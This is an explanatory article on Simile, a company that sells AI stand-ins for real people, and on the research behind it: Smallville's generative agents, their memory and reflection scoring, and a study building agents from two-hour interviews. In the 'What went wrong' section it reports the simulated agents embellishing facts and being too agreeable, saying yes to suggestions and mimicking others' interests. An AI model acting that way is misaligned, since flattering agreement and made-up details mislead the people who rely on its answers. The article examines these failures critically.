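# Simile and the simulation of human behavior with AI

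## Simile, its founders and its funding

Simile, a company based in Palo Alto, California, builds AI stand-ins for real people and sells access to the stand-ins. A firm that wants to know how its customers would respond to a new product, a price or an advertisement can question them instead of running a survey. Three computer scientists from Stanford University, Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, founded the company in 2025 with Lainie Yallen, who had worked on the commercial side of AI startups. Investors put $100 million into Simile in February 2026 and $200 million more in July, when they valued it at $2 billion.

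One early customer, the American pharmacy and health insurance company CVS Health, wanted more patients to take their prescribed drugs. Millions never collect their prescriptions, and many others stop partway through the course. According to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, CVS consulted Simile's "agentic twins" of 400,000 people about this problem in 2025. CVS Health's paper on the program confirms that the company uses Simile's technology, with uses that include testing digital products before release.

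Bain Capital Ventures, one of Simile's investors, says in *The Human Layer of AI* that the CVS program is based on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants. Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, gives nearly the same figures for SocSci210, a research dataset with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 social science experiments. So the 400,000 are probably participants in academic experiments rather than CVS customers, and CVS may have questioned a model trained on all their responses, not 400,000 separate twins. Neither Bain nor the Times report explains why the figures match.

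The product is a website. Park said on a podcast in October 2026 that customers use it to define whom they want to talk to and what to ask. (Business Insider reported the remarks, and Simplify's *Simile*, a company profile on a job site, reproduces them.) Simile charges partly by the number of stand-ins, which can run into the millions. If a customer needs a group that Simile does not yet cover, the company finds real members of it. Park described the process in Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a podcast interview. Simile reaches people through partners such as the polling company Gallup, spends perhaps fifteen minutes collecting answers from each, builds a stand-in from each person's answers and loads the group onto the site. The customer can then ask questions that the real people never answered. The customer is paying for predictions of how those people would answer, and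 the accuracy of those predictions needs evidence.

### The basic terms

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. The prompt is the text a user gives it, which can include background and instructions as well as a question. A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data so that its makers or others can adapt it to many tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A user can adapt such a model with a better prompt, without changing the model itself. Developers can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on data chosen for one purpose.

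In research on simulated people, an agent is a language model set up to answer or act as a particular person, real or invented. Elsewhere in AI, the word usually means a program that carries out tasks on its own. A digital twin is an agent built from data about one real person. Simile calls it an "agentic twin".

Sonya Huang, who interviewed Park for Sequoia, asked why Simile needs data from real people when it could make an agent by simply telling Claude that it is a 34-year-old woman living in a metropolitan area. Park replied that language models learn largely from what people have said online, but people often say one thing and do another. Simile therefore collects records of behavior. It also asks people to tell the story of their lives, because Park thinks that knowing where someone grew up and which decisions they found hard helps connect their attitudes to their actions. Park gave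 no measurement to support this explanation.

### From a Stanford laboratory to a company

Park, who was 32 at the time of the July round, was an oil painter before he became a computer scientist. He holds degrees from Swarthmore College and the University of Illinois, according to his speaker biography for the RAISE Summit. He started Simile while finishing his doctorate at Stanford, where his advisors were Liang and Bernstein, both professors of computer science.

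Liang led the 2021 paper that coined the term "foundation model". Toolradar, a software directory, lists him as Simile's chief scientist. Common Crawl, which he advises, reports in its profile *Percy Liang* that he also co-founded Together AI and Marin, an effort to build frontier models (the most capable general models of their time) in the open. Bernstein works on human-computer interaction and co-wrote the ImageNet paper, which helped establish modern computer vision. Yallen held commercial roles at the AI startups Hebbia and Valence.

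Park told Huang how the research became a company. He began at Stanford in 2020, shortly before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. His colleagues marveled that such a model could classify and generate text without special training. Park was more struck by how much human behavior it had absorbed from the web. His field was social computing, which studies how software shapes the way people deal with one another. Designers in that field could test whether a button worked before release, but they could learn how a million users would treat each other only by releasing the product and watching.

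In 2022 Park, Liang, Bernstein and others published Social Simulacra, a system that filled a planned online forum with thousands of invented members so that the forum's designer could see how they might behave under a given set of rules. Smallville, a simulated town whose 25 agents remembered events, made plans and talked to one another, followed in 2023. Social scientists wrote to ask whether they could run their experiments in it. Soon executives and board members of large companies, some on visits to Stanford, asked whether they could use it to answer questions about their markets.

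Park says he became convinced about half a year after the Smallville paper that the work could become a company. He explains the decision using two terms from computer science, breadth-first search, which looks a little way down every path, and depth-first search, which follows one path to its end. He calls a company "a machine for depth-first search" and thinks research laboratories search breadth-first and rarely finish the job.

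According to Park, the corporate interest came first, and the team then decided to check whether agents could match real people. The researchers built agents of about a thousand Americans, and the agents predicted people's responses 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own. That result made the three comfortable offering the method to customers, and they began to talk about a company. The researchers therefore learned whether they had something to sell from the same study that supports Simile's reputation. This is no reason to disbelieve the published result, but it makes replications by people without a stake in the company more valuable than usual.

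### Two rounds of funding

Simile announced its first funding round on February 12, 2026. It was a Series A, the usual name for a startup's first large sale of shares to venture capital firms. Index Ventures led the round. Simile's launch statement, *The Simulation Company*, lists the other backers: the firms Hanabi, A* and Bain Capital Ventures, and individuals including Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the ImageNet project, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora. Latham & Watkins (2026), which acted for Simile, and Fenwick, which acted for Index, have both confirmed the deal. Nobody disclosed the valuation.

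Some of these people knew each other well. Li and Karpathy are Bernstein's co-authors on the ImageNet paper. Shardul Shah, the Index partner behind the deal, wrote in the Index Ventures post *Life, the Universe, and Simile* that Simile had hired people who had been "in the Index family" through several stages of their careers. One of them was evidently Mihika Kapoor, Simile's head of product. Shah invested because of the founders' imagination, the team, and stronger demand from large companies than any he had seen since the early days of Wiz, a cloud security company. He later told the Times that the first thing Park said to him was that he wanted to simulate the entire planet. Shah's post includes no figures on how accurate the simulations are.

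The second round followed on July 30, less than six months later. Simile raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, though Bain gives the sum as "more than $200 million". Greenoaks led the round, and Index, Hanabi, A* and Bain invested again. If the $2 billion includes the new money, as Turing Post reports, the investors in this round received roughly a tenth of the company.

CVS Health Ventures, the investment arm of CVS, also took part. The Times and Daily Research News' *Funds and Two Billion Valuation for Simile* (2026) both count it among the existing investors. The published list of February backers does not name it, but that list ends with "and others". Park told Huang that the head of customer insights at CVS had read his paper on the thousand agents and wanted the method for CVS, and that this executive's cousin knew Park. CVS is now Simile's best-known customer and also owns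 a share of the company, so it has a financial interest in the product it praises.

The business figures come from the company and its investors. Bain reports that revenue grew fivefold in the five months after launch and that the staff passed 50. Bain gives no starting figure, so the growth rate doesn't show how large revenue is, and Simplify notes that no audited data on revenue, customer retention or contracts exist. Reports differ on how many people Simile's data comes from. In July the Times reported input from "a few million people", gathered with Gallup and other partners. In October Park said partners provide data from more than 40 million. He may have been counting everyone the partners can reach.

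The $300 million reported in headlines from the same month was Park's total for the first two rounds, not a third round. In the most recent news, Disney accepted Simile into its 2026 accelerator, a four-month program for startups. At the program's demonstration day in November, Disney described Simile's work with Walt Disney World on how guests plan their visits, including the names and descriptions of products.

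### What Simile says it is building

Simile wrote in its launch statement that it is developing a foundation model that predicts human behavior "in any situation, at any scale". Taken literally, this means one model would predict equally well the behavior of a patient deciding whether to take a pill, a shopper in front of a shelf and an analyst on an earnings call. The company has since added the goal of simulating all eight billion people on Earth.

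The founders and their colleagues have published narrower work. According to Turing Post, researchers fine-tuned an existing language model, Qwen, on the SocSci210 responses. SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026) reports that Simile spent seven months developing its commercial model and trained it on interviews with hundreds of people, transaction logs and text from scientific journals. In October, Park still described the company as "creating" a foundation model of human behavior.

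The founders argue that simulating what people will actually do requires a different kind of model from one built to give correct answers. In what appears to be a longer draft of Simile's *The Simulation Company*, the team wrote that the first act of the AI era had aimed at correct outputs from expert knowledge, and that "the next frontier isn't correctness". Park similarly told Huang that the large AI laboratories want rational machines that excel at problems with an objective answer, whereas people are irrational and differ in their values and tastes. Simile wants a model that is "as human as possible", with parts that can represent the views of different groups, and does not need it to be superhuman.

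Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients would ignore a reminder to collect their pills and 40 would act on it. A model that predicts the most likely response for each patient, with no information to tell them apart, would predict that all 100 ignore it. That is correct for 60 patients, but CVS needs the share who respond, and the prediction for that share is zero instead of 40%. Medical advice would not help estimate it either, since every doctor would say that the patients should collect their pills.

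A forecast of behavior has a correct answer too, which is what people went on to do, and Simile checks its agents against it. But Simile aims to predict a spread of human responses rather than one best response. Park makes the stronger claim that general models' ability to simulate people has "sort of plateaued" as the models grow, though he gave no figures. If he is wrong, and each new frontier model imitates people better than the last, Simile has less reason to train its own, though its data on real people could still be worth paying for.

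Kapoor told the Times that the current product's responses are between 85 and 99 percent accurate, depending on the scenario and the population. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, points out that these figures are Simile's own and that the premise is contested. The Times report gives no method for them, so they cannot be compared with the 85 percent from the study of a thousand Americans, which measures agents against how consistently people repeat their own answers.

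A customer with a new question would want to know where in that range the answer falls. Simile proposes a "confidence model" that predicts the accuracy of every simulation. PYMNTS's *Simile Raises $200 Million for AI Digital Twin Service*, which draws on the company's July announcement, lists this model among the things the new funding will help develop, but Daily Research News says Simile already offers it.

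## How generative agents remember, reflect and plan

The research that led to Simile began with SimReddit, a tool for people who design online forums. Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) built it for planned communities on the discussion site Reddit and described it in *Social Simulacra*.

The designer gives the program a goal for the community, some rules and about ten personas, each a name with a short description such as "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer". GPT-3 expands these into a thousand personas and writes posts and replies in their names. The designer can then add a troll or a moderator to a thread, or generate the thread again to see how else it might have gone.

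To test the tool, Park and colleagues recreated 50 Reddit communities that had opened after GPT-3's release, and showed participants a real conversation next to a generated one. Participants mistook the generated conversation for the real one 41 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. When paid workers wrote the fake conversations, the error rate was 32 percent. Sixteen designers also tried the tool on their own forums. One, who was planning a forum about events in Pittsburgh, found invented members looking for company on sightseeing trips, a use the designer had not considered. The researchers wrote that "perfect resemblance to reality is not the goal", and did not present the conversations as forecasts.

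GPT-3 wrote each invented member's replies from a one-line persona, the forum's goal and rules, and the thread so far, so nothing that happened to a member in one thread carried over to the next. Smallville followed a year later, and its agents keep a record of everything that happens to them.

### The memory stream

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues placed 25 agents in a small town that looks like the computer game The Sims, with houses, a café, a college and a pharmacy. The agents ran on the language model gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. Each agent starts as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, runs the pharmacy, lives with his wife Mei and his son Eddy, and likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom. The program splits this paragraph into separate statements, which become John's first memories.

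Everything John perceives afterwards goes into the same list, the memory stream. An entry is a sentence in plain English with two times attached, when the program created it and when the program last retrieved it. Most entries are dull. "The refrigerator is empty" is a typical one. (Words such as "remember" and "decide" are shorthand here, as Park and colleagues point out: a program picks out stored text, and a language model continues it.)

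After a day in the town the stream is too long for the prompt, and the irrelevant entries would distract the model anyway. Summarizing doesn't work well either. When the researchers condensed all the experiences of Isabella, who works at the café, and asked what she was passionate about, the model produced something vague about collaborations and cleanliness. When the program selected only the memories that bore on the question, the answer was about making people feel welcome and planning events such as a Valentine's Day party. So the design depends on choosing the right memories, and it does this with a score:

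score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

The three α's are weights, and the researchers set all of them to 1.

A memory's recency score is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved it. The score falls by half a percent an hour, so it takes nearly six days to halve. Each retrieval resets it to 1, so a memory that is retrieved often keeps a high score.

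The language model rates each memory's importance once, as a whole number from 1 to 10, when the program creates the memory. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a breakup or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model gave a 2 to cleaning up a room and an 8 to asking a crush out on a date.

The program scores each memory's relevance to the situation by comparing embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that lie close together for texts with similar meanings. It makes one embedding of the memory and another of a query describing the situation, then calculates their cosine similarity, which is higher the closer the two are in direction.

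The three quantities have different ranges, so the program rescales each to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. It subtracts the lowest value among the memories and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest values.

Suppose that at 8 a.m. on Valentine's Day, someone asks Maria, a student, about her plans for the evening, and that she has only three memories. The importance ratings below follow the examples above, but the hours and similarities are invented.

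| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled and added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria is cleaning up her room | 1 | 0.995 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maria asked Klaus to the party | 10 | 0.951 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.79 + 0.75 + 1.00 | 2.54 |
| The college accepted Maria | 48 | 0.786 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 0.25 | 1.25 |

For the invitation, the rescaled recency is (0.951 − 0.786) ÷ (0.995 − 0.786) = 0.79. The invitation ranks first, so the program would put it into the prompt. Without rescaling, the totals would be 3.20, 9.75 and 11.14, and Maria would talk about her college acceptance when asked about her evening, because importance has by far the widest range. In a real run, the program ranks the whole stream this way and adds memories to the prompt, starting with the highest-ranked, until the prompt is full.

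Park and colleagues chose this method because it worked. They did not fit the weights or the rate of decay to measurements of human memory.

### Reflection

Retrieval alone gives an agent only separate incidents to work from. When the student Klaus was asked which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, his dormitory neighbor. He chose Wolfgang because Wolfgang appeared most often in his memories, although the two only ever passed each other in the hallway.

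Reflection is meant to fix this. The program adds up the importance ratings of an agent's latest observations and starts a reflection when the sum exceeds 150. Reaching that total would take about 75 events as minor as cleaning a room, or 19 as important as asking someone out. In practice, the agents reflected two or three times a day.

The program first gives the language model the agent's 100 most recent memories and asks for the three most salient questions it could answer from them, such as what Klaus is passionate about. It then retrieves the memories that score highest for each question and asks the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the memories that support it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The program stores each insight in the memory stream with pointers to its evidence. Later reflections can build on earlier ones, so an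 agent's view of itself forms a tree with observations at the bottom and increasingly general statements above them. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who also cares about research.

The same arrangement lets mistakes spread, because a wrong insight is stored in the stream alongside the observations and can serve as evidence for later insights. Du (2026), in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, warns that one bad entry can pollute an agent's memory for many steps.

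### Plans

A language model that picks only the next plausible action can produce a sequence that is implausible as a whole. Given Klaus's background and the time, the model had him eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1 p.m.

To plan an agent's day, the model uses a description of the agent and a summary of the previous day to write an outline of five to eight items. It then breaks the outline into hour-long blocks, and those into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Eddy, who studies music, might plan to compose from 1 to 5 p.m., with a snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05. The program stores plans in the memory stream too, so it can retrieve them together with observations and reflections.

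At every time step, the program records what the agent perceives and uses the model to determine whether the agent should carry on or react. Most observations change nothing. But when John comes home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden, the program retrieves what John knows about Eddy, including that Eddy walks while he thinks about music. From this, the model generates a suggestion that John ask about the composition. The program then rewrites John's plan from that moment on and generates the conversation line by line from each agent's memories of the other.

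### The tests in Smallville

The researchers first tested the agents by interviewing them individually. The 25 questions covered self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to surprises ("Your breakfast is burning!") and reflection. Five sources answered for each agent: the full design, three versions with parts removed, and a paid worker who had watched a replay of the agent's life and wrote answers in its voice. Then 100 participants, who could watch the replay and read the agent's memory stream, ranked the answers from most to least believable.

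Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live uses to rank players. The last column below estimates how often the full design would beat each alternative. It assumes that Park and colleagues used TrueSkill's default settings, which they do not confirm.

| Source of the answers | Rating | Full design would win |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 | – |
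| No reflection | 26.88 | 69% |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 | 76% |
| Paid worker | 22.95 | 88% |
| No observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 | 93% |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the paid workers and the version without any memory. Removing reflection lowered the score by three points, and removing planning as well lowered it by just over one more. However, the reduced versions answered from memories that the full design had collected over two days in the town, rather than collecting their own, and the researchers think this understates the differences.

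The paid workers weren't actors or experts, and the researchers had to replace the answers of four of them because the writing was incoherent or out of character. Park and colleagues call the comparison with these workers a check of basic competence, and it doesn't show that the agents were more human than people.

The second test covered the whole town over two game days. At the start, only Sam knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew that she wanted to give a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 8 of the 25 agents knew about Sam and 13 knew about the party. The researchers traced each case to a conversation in the agent's memory, so none of them had made it up. The share of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs.

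Isabella had invited 12 agents, and five came. One of them was Klaus, whom Maria had asked to go with her, although Park told Sequoia Capital that Klaus did the asking. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had conflicts, including a painter who was preparing for a show, and four said they were interested but made no plan to go. In advance, the researchers had written only Isabella's wish to give a party and Maria's crush on Klaus.

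This was impressive in 2023, since a game developer would normally have had to script the party for every character. But the counts come from a single run, with no real town to compare them with, so it is unclear whether five guests out of 12 invited is a realistic turnout or a poor one.

### What went wrong

The agents sometimes failed to retrieve relevant memories. Rajiv said he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom wasn't sure there was a party, even though he was certain he had to discuss the election with Isabella there, because the program had retrieved his memory of that plan but not his memory of hearing about the party.

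The agents also embellished what they knew. Isabella added that Sam would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko said that her neighbor Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*, a detail that came from the language model's knowledge of the eighteenth-century economist.

Agents also made errors about places. As they learned of more locations, some began to have lunch at the bar. A few entered shops after closing time, or walked into an occupied single-person bathroom because they assumed it had room for several people, as dormitory bathrooms usually do.

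The agents were too agreeable, which is the most serious failure for anyone who wants to simulate customers. Park and colleagues suspect the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests helpfully. Mei greeted her own husband formally and ended their conversation by telling him it was good talking to him. Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a networking event to her party, and she rarely said no. After a while she described herself as very interested in literature. If a company asked such agents whether they would like a new product, they would probably say yes too often.

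### Why believable is not the same as accurate

Behavior can be believable, meaning that the people who watch it find it plausible, without accurately predicting what a real person would do. Participants in the Smallville study could check an agent's answers against its recorded memories, so they did measure a kind of consistency. But the agent Klaus was an invented character, so they could not compare his behavior with that of a real counterpart.

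If a pharmacy asks an agent whether it will collect its pills, "I'll get them on my way home" and "I can't afford them this month" are both believable answers. A judge could give both the highest rating, though only one can match what the real patient does. The problem is worse for groups, because a hundred agents could each give a convincing reason for collecting their pills when only 40 of the real patients would go. Judges can only compare an answer with what they already expect of people, and a company that could rely on those expectations wouldn't need a simulation.

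*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) tested how accurately language models reproduce what online shoppers do. Across 31,865 real shopping sessions with 230,965 actions, models working from prompts alone reproduced the shoppers' actions with 11.86 percent accuracy. The test is demanding because a shopper can do many different things on one page, so the figure shouldn't be compared with percentages from surveys with a handful of possible answers. Still, models of the kind that researchers had praised as believable got most of the shoppers' actions wrong.

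Many studies still test only for believability. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 simulations built on language models. In 22 of them the main check was subjective judgment, sometimes by a language model, and 15 had no other check. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) places believability at the lowest level of evidence. It may be enough for brainstorming and prototypes, which is what the designers used SimReddit for, but not for predicting what would happen if a company changed its prices, because the answer depends on whether the simulation contains the causes of real customers' behavior.

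*Bias Cascade* (2026) points to earlier work in which a simulation reached the right outcome through the wrong process. Such a simulation could match last year's sales and then fail when the company tried something new. The paper also notes that models whose social knowledge agrees with people's can still fail to reproduce the effects found in experiments.

Park and colleagues did not claim that Smallville simulated real people accurately. They warned researchers and designers against replacing real people with the agents, and recommended using the agents for early prototypes and for tests that would be difficult or risky with real people. To justify selling predictions, Simile has to rely on later work, in which the researchers modeled agents on real people and compared the agents with those people.

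### What has changed since 2023

The Smallville results come from a language model that is now several generations old. Some of the errors, such as the crowded bathroom, would probably be rarer today. Simulating 25 agents for two days cost thousands of dollars and took several days.

Cheaper versions appeared within months. Kaiya, Naim and colleagues (2023), in *Lyfe Agents*, cut the cost to about 50 cents per agent per hour, which they put at 30 to 100 times less than Smallville's. They called the language model less often and changed how the agents' memory worked. Their program groups similar recent memories, stores a summary of each group and deletes old memories that closely resemble new ones. In a simulated murder mystery, agents with this memory did better than agents that kept everything in one plain list. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024), which also aimed to cut costs, found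 that the variety of behavior agents produce eventually stops growing in an environment that never changes.

Later systems also give the language model more control over memory. Smallville retrieves memories by a fixed rule, which the model influences only by rating each memory's importance. Du describes later systems, such as MemGPT, that gave the model commands for saving and searching its own records. In some of the newest systems, developers train the model by trial and reward to decide what to store, summarize or discard.

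According to *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a long-lived agent needs several things besides good search, including rules for what to store, checks for contradictions, a way to replace outdated facts, and the ability to decline to answer when its memory is weak. Smallville's agents had almost none of these. Some newer systems store memories as a graph of people, events and relations. This makes it easier to trace who told what to whom, but one wrong link can lead to many wrong answers later. Models can also take in much more text at once than in 2023, but Han and colleagues argue that this isn't memory, because a model with a long prompt still has no method for deciding what to keep, correct or delete.

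In Latent Space's *Simulation*, a 2026 podcast interview, Park said his team had considered storing Smallville's memories in a graph or training a special model, but settled on plain text because language models are good at reasoning about text. He still sees the strength of that choice, and noted that some current personal assistants also store information about their users in a text file. But he said that finding and making sense of the right material in a very large record takes a lot of work, and that there are "certain things you just cannot shape just by prompting the model".

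According to Park, a prompt with the right memories is enough if the model already has what he calls the "social physics" of a situation, meaning the regularities in how people behave. Otherwise, better retrieval will not help, and developers have to train the model further. Park doubts that current models have fully learned this social physics, because what people say online differs from what they do.

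In 2023 Park and his colleagues expected the basic design of memory, planning and reflection to stay the same while the language models it relied on improved. Park now thinks the usual improvements aren't enough. He told Latent Space that frontier models predict behavior with 50 to 60 percent accuracy for the general population and sometimes only 20 to 30 percent for narrower groups, while customers want 85 percent. He did not explain how Simile measured this, and Simile has an obvious interest in the conclusion because it trains its own models. The shopping study gives him some independent support, since further training on records of real clicks greatly improved the models' predictions.

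## How an interview becomes an agent

To check an agent against a real person, researchers need enough information about that person to build the agent, and a separate set of the person's answers to compare with the agent's. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected both from 1,052 American adults between June and August 2024. One participant grew up in a rural town "where there are actually more cows than people" and later became part owner of a business where they had started as a worker. Like everyone else in the study, this participant talked to a computer program for two hours, completed a long set of surveys and experiments, and repeated the surveys and experiments two weeks later.

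### Who took part

The research firm Bovitz recruited US residents aged 18 or over, with quotas for age, gender, region, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and political party. Participants received $60 for the first phase and $30 for the second, plus up to $10 in each phase depending on their choices in some games. The researchers wanted 1,000 people to finish, enough to detect the effects in the experiments they planned to repeat. They started with 1,300, expected about a fifth to drop out, and kept 1,052.

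The first version of the paper calls this a representative sample, while a 2026 revision calls it a quota sample, which is more accurate. Quotas control how many people come from each group, but they don't make those people typical of the group. Everyone in this sample was willing to talk in English to a machine about their life for two hours. The sample also missed several of its targets.

| Group | Share of sample | Target |
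|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 2.3% | 10.6% |
| Associate degree | 17.6% | 8.8% |
| Aged 65 or over | 16.4% | 20.7% |
| Women | 56.4% | 50.9% |
| Democrats | 35.3% | 27.0% |
| Republicans | 26.4% | 27.0% |
| South | 30.2% | 38.0% |

The education gap matters most. Only 24 participants had not finished high school, where the target implied more than 110, so the study provides little evidence about how this group would respond. The shortfall in the South may not be real, because the researchers recorded where participants lived at age 16, not in 2024, and used that earlier location for the regional figures.

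### Two hours with Isabella

According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, the team built an AI interviewer to standardize the interviews and reduce the workload. Interviewing 1,052 people for two hours each would take one person more than a year of full-time work.

The program introduced itself as Isabella, an AI assistant. Participants read the first two lines of *The Great Gatsby* aloud to test their microphones, and then Isabella asked them to tell the story of their lives.

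That question comes from the American Voices Project, in which sociologists interview a cross-section of Americans for about three hours each. Park and colleagues shortened its script, mainly by cutting detailed questions about spending and the pandemic. The remaining 99 questions cover family, work, health, politics, policing, race, religion, money and hopes for the future. Each has a time limit, and the limits add up to just under two hours. The life story gets more than ten minutes, political views get about five, and the participant's highest degree gets 15 seconds. The researchers chose a script from outside the team so that they could not tailor the questions to the tests they would give the agents.

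Isabella reads each scripted question word for word. What happens next depends on the answer:

1. When the participant has been silent for four seconds, the recording stops and a speech-recognition model turns the answer into text.
2. The language model GPT-4o condenses what the participant has revealed into short notes, such as a place of birth or a love of the outdoors.
3. GPT-4o receives the notes, the last 5,000 characters of the conversation and the goal of the current question. It writes a brief assessment of whether the participant has met the goal, and then either a follow-up question or a decision to move on.
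4. A speech model reads the next question aloud, usually within another four seconds.

The notes are a small version of the reflections in Smallville. The researchers used them because language models tended to overlook parts of a very long prompt.

If a participant answers a question about their profession with "I am a dentist," the program moves on, but if someone says they enjoyed nature as a child in New Hampshire, it asks about favorite trails. The participant from the rural town said that their childhood had not been great. Isabella responded with sympathy and asked about high school, and the participant described a long depression and how much Pink Floyd's album *The Wall* had helped, details that a questionnaire would be unlikely to bring up.

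Isabella asked an average of 82 follow-up questions per interview, so nearly half of all questions were unscripted. Participants spoke an average of 6,491 words, with a standard deviation of 2,541, so some agents are based on much less material than others.

Before the main study, the team ran 35 pilot interviews, 25 with the program and 10 with human interviewers. The researchers judged the transcripts to be of similar quality, and agents built from the two kinds predicted survey answers equally well. But with so few interviews, the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

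### The surveys and the return

After the interview, participants answered questions from the General Social Survey, which has tracked the views and circumstances of Americans since 1972. The researchers used 177 of its multiple-choice questions and six that ask for a number. Participants then filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire and played five games for money. In one, they received $5 and decided how much to give to a stranger. Finally, they took part in five experiments. In one, each participant read about a nursing home employee who had switched patients' medications, either deliberately or by accident, with the version chosen at random.

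Two weeks later, participants repeated all of this except the interview. The second round showed how often they gave the same answer twice.

Park told Latent Space that the team built the agents during the two-week gap and tested them on what participants did after they came back. The paper, however, compares the agents with the first set of answers, given before the gap. The agents therefore reproduced answers from the same phase of the study as the interview, and did not forecast what people would say later. Scoring them against the second set changes the results only slightly.

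### What goes into the prompt

Smallville's program had to choose which memories to put in the language model's prompt, because an agent's full record was too long. A two-hour interview is short enough to fit, so when someone questions an agent, the program puts the entire transcript into the prompt.

In the revised study, which uses the language model Claude Opus 5.5, the prompt begins with an instruction to answer as a specific real person would, based only on what the model can infer about them. The transcript comes next, followed by up to four survey questions with their answer options. The model must return one of the options word for word, or a number within the allowed range. In experiments with several steps, the program also adds a short account of what the agent has already seen and done.

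The agent for the participant from the rural town consists of a transcript and some instructions, and a general language model supplies everything else. No participant has a model of their own, so the researchers could rebuild all 1,052 agents with a newer model in 2026 without interviewing anyone again.

The first version of the study had an extra step, in which GPT-4o read each transcript four times, as a psychologist, a behavioral economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and wrote up to 20 observations in each role. In one case the "psychologist" noted a man's strong desire for independence, and the "political scientist" noted that he was a Republican who supported abortion rights and legal marijuana. For every survey question, the model first picked the most suitable expert, and the program added that expert's notes to the transcript. GPT-4o then had to describe the kind of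 person who would choose each option, consider why the participant might choose it, weigh the options and predict the answer.

Park and colleagues dropped the expert notes from the revised version because the notes made no difference to performance. The step-by-step reasoning also made no difference when they tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 64 participants. Reflection had made the Smallville agents more believable, but a capable model with a full transcript apparently gains nothing from notes when predicting survey answers.

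The researchers also built comparison agents by replacing the transcript with other material, such as a few facts about age, race, gender and politics, a paragraph participants wrote about themselves, or their answers to other survey questions.

### Keeping the answers out

An agent is built from a participant's interview, without their survey answers, but the interview and the General Social Survey cover some of the same facts. Both cover, for example, whether the participant's mother worked for pay for at least a year while the participant was growing up. An agent that answers such a question correctly is retrieving the answer from the interview rather than predicting it.

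To find these overlaps, the researchers had a language model compare 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions. It flagged 24 survey questions, which the researchers confirmed by hand. They found two more, and an independent coder who checked 500 of the pairs found another. The researchers removed all 27 from the scoring, leaving 150. One of the 27 removed was about the participant's astrological sign, which can be worked out from the date of birth they had given Isabella. Including the 27 would have raised the agents' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

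Agents built from survey answers need a different safeguard because their prompt contains the survey itself. Before asking a question, the program removes it from the prompt, and for the personality questionnaire it removes every item on the same trait. But the survey has pairs of questions, on subjects such as citizenship and the 2016 election, in which one answer reveals the other. For about one question in 20, the answers left in the prompt still state the one the agent has to predict.

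### Retrieval and inference

Even without the 27 overlapping questions, a transcript can contain the answer to a survey question. For example, a participant talking about their health might say that they are disabled and cannot work, which also answers the survey's question about employment. The model then only has to find the answer in the transcript, which Park and colleagues call retrieval.

The model can also infer an answer. The survey asks whether participants have a supervisor at work. In the researchers' example, a participant has told Isabella that they are enrolled in school, so the model can reason that they probably have no job and therefore no supervisor. That inference would be wrong for a student who works evenings in a shop. Inferring this is much safer for a participant who had been on disability for about 17 years and so almost certainly had no supervisor.

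The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and judge whether each one stated or implied the answers to the 150 scored questions. The interviews stated the answer to 10.5 percent of the questions, and either stated or implied it for 41.4 percent. For a typical participant, an agent could therefore look up about 16 answers and infer 46, while the transcript offers no clear basis for the other 88. The same model plays the agents, so the boundary between an implied answer and a guess partly reflects its own judgment.

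| Type of question | Stated or implied | Stated outright |
|---|---|---|
| Self-descriptions | 72% | 16% |
| Facts and behavior | 70% | 32% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 26% | 2% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 24% | 1% |

Interviews provide much better information about the facts of a person's life than about their specific opinions, although Isabella asks about politics at some length. When a transcript supports an inference about an opinion, the support can be thin. One participant described themselves as "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations", which the model counted as a basis for inferring their view of the death penalty. The same reasoning would give the wrong answer for the Republican who supports abortion rights if he had not mentioned the exception himself. Interviews provide even less information about how people play money games. No participant said how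 they would play, and the model found some basis for inferring it in only 5.5 percent of cases.

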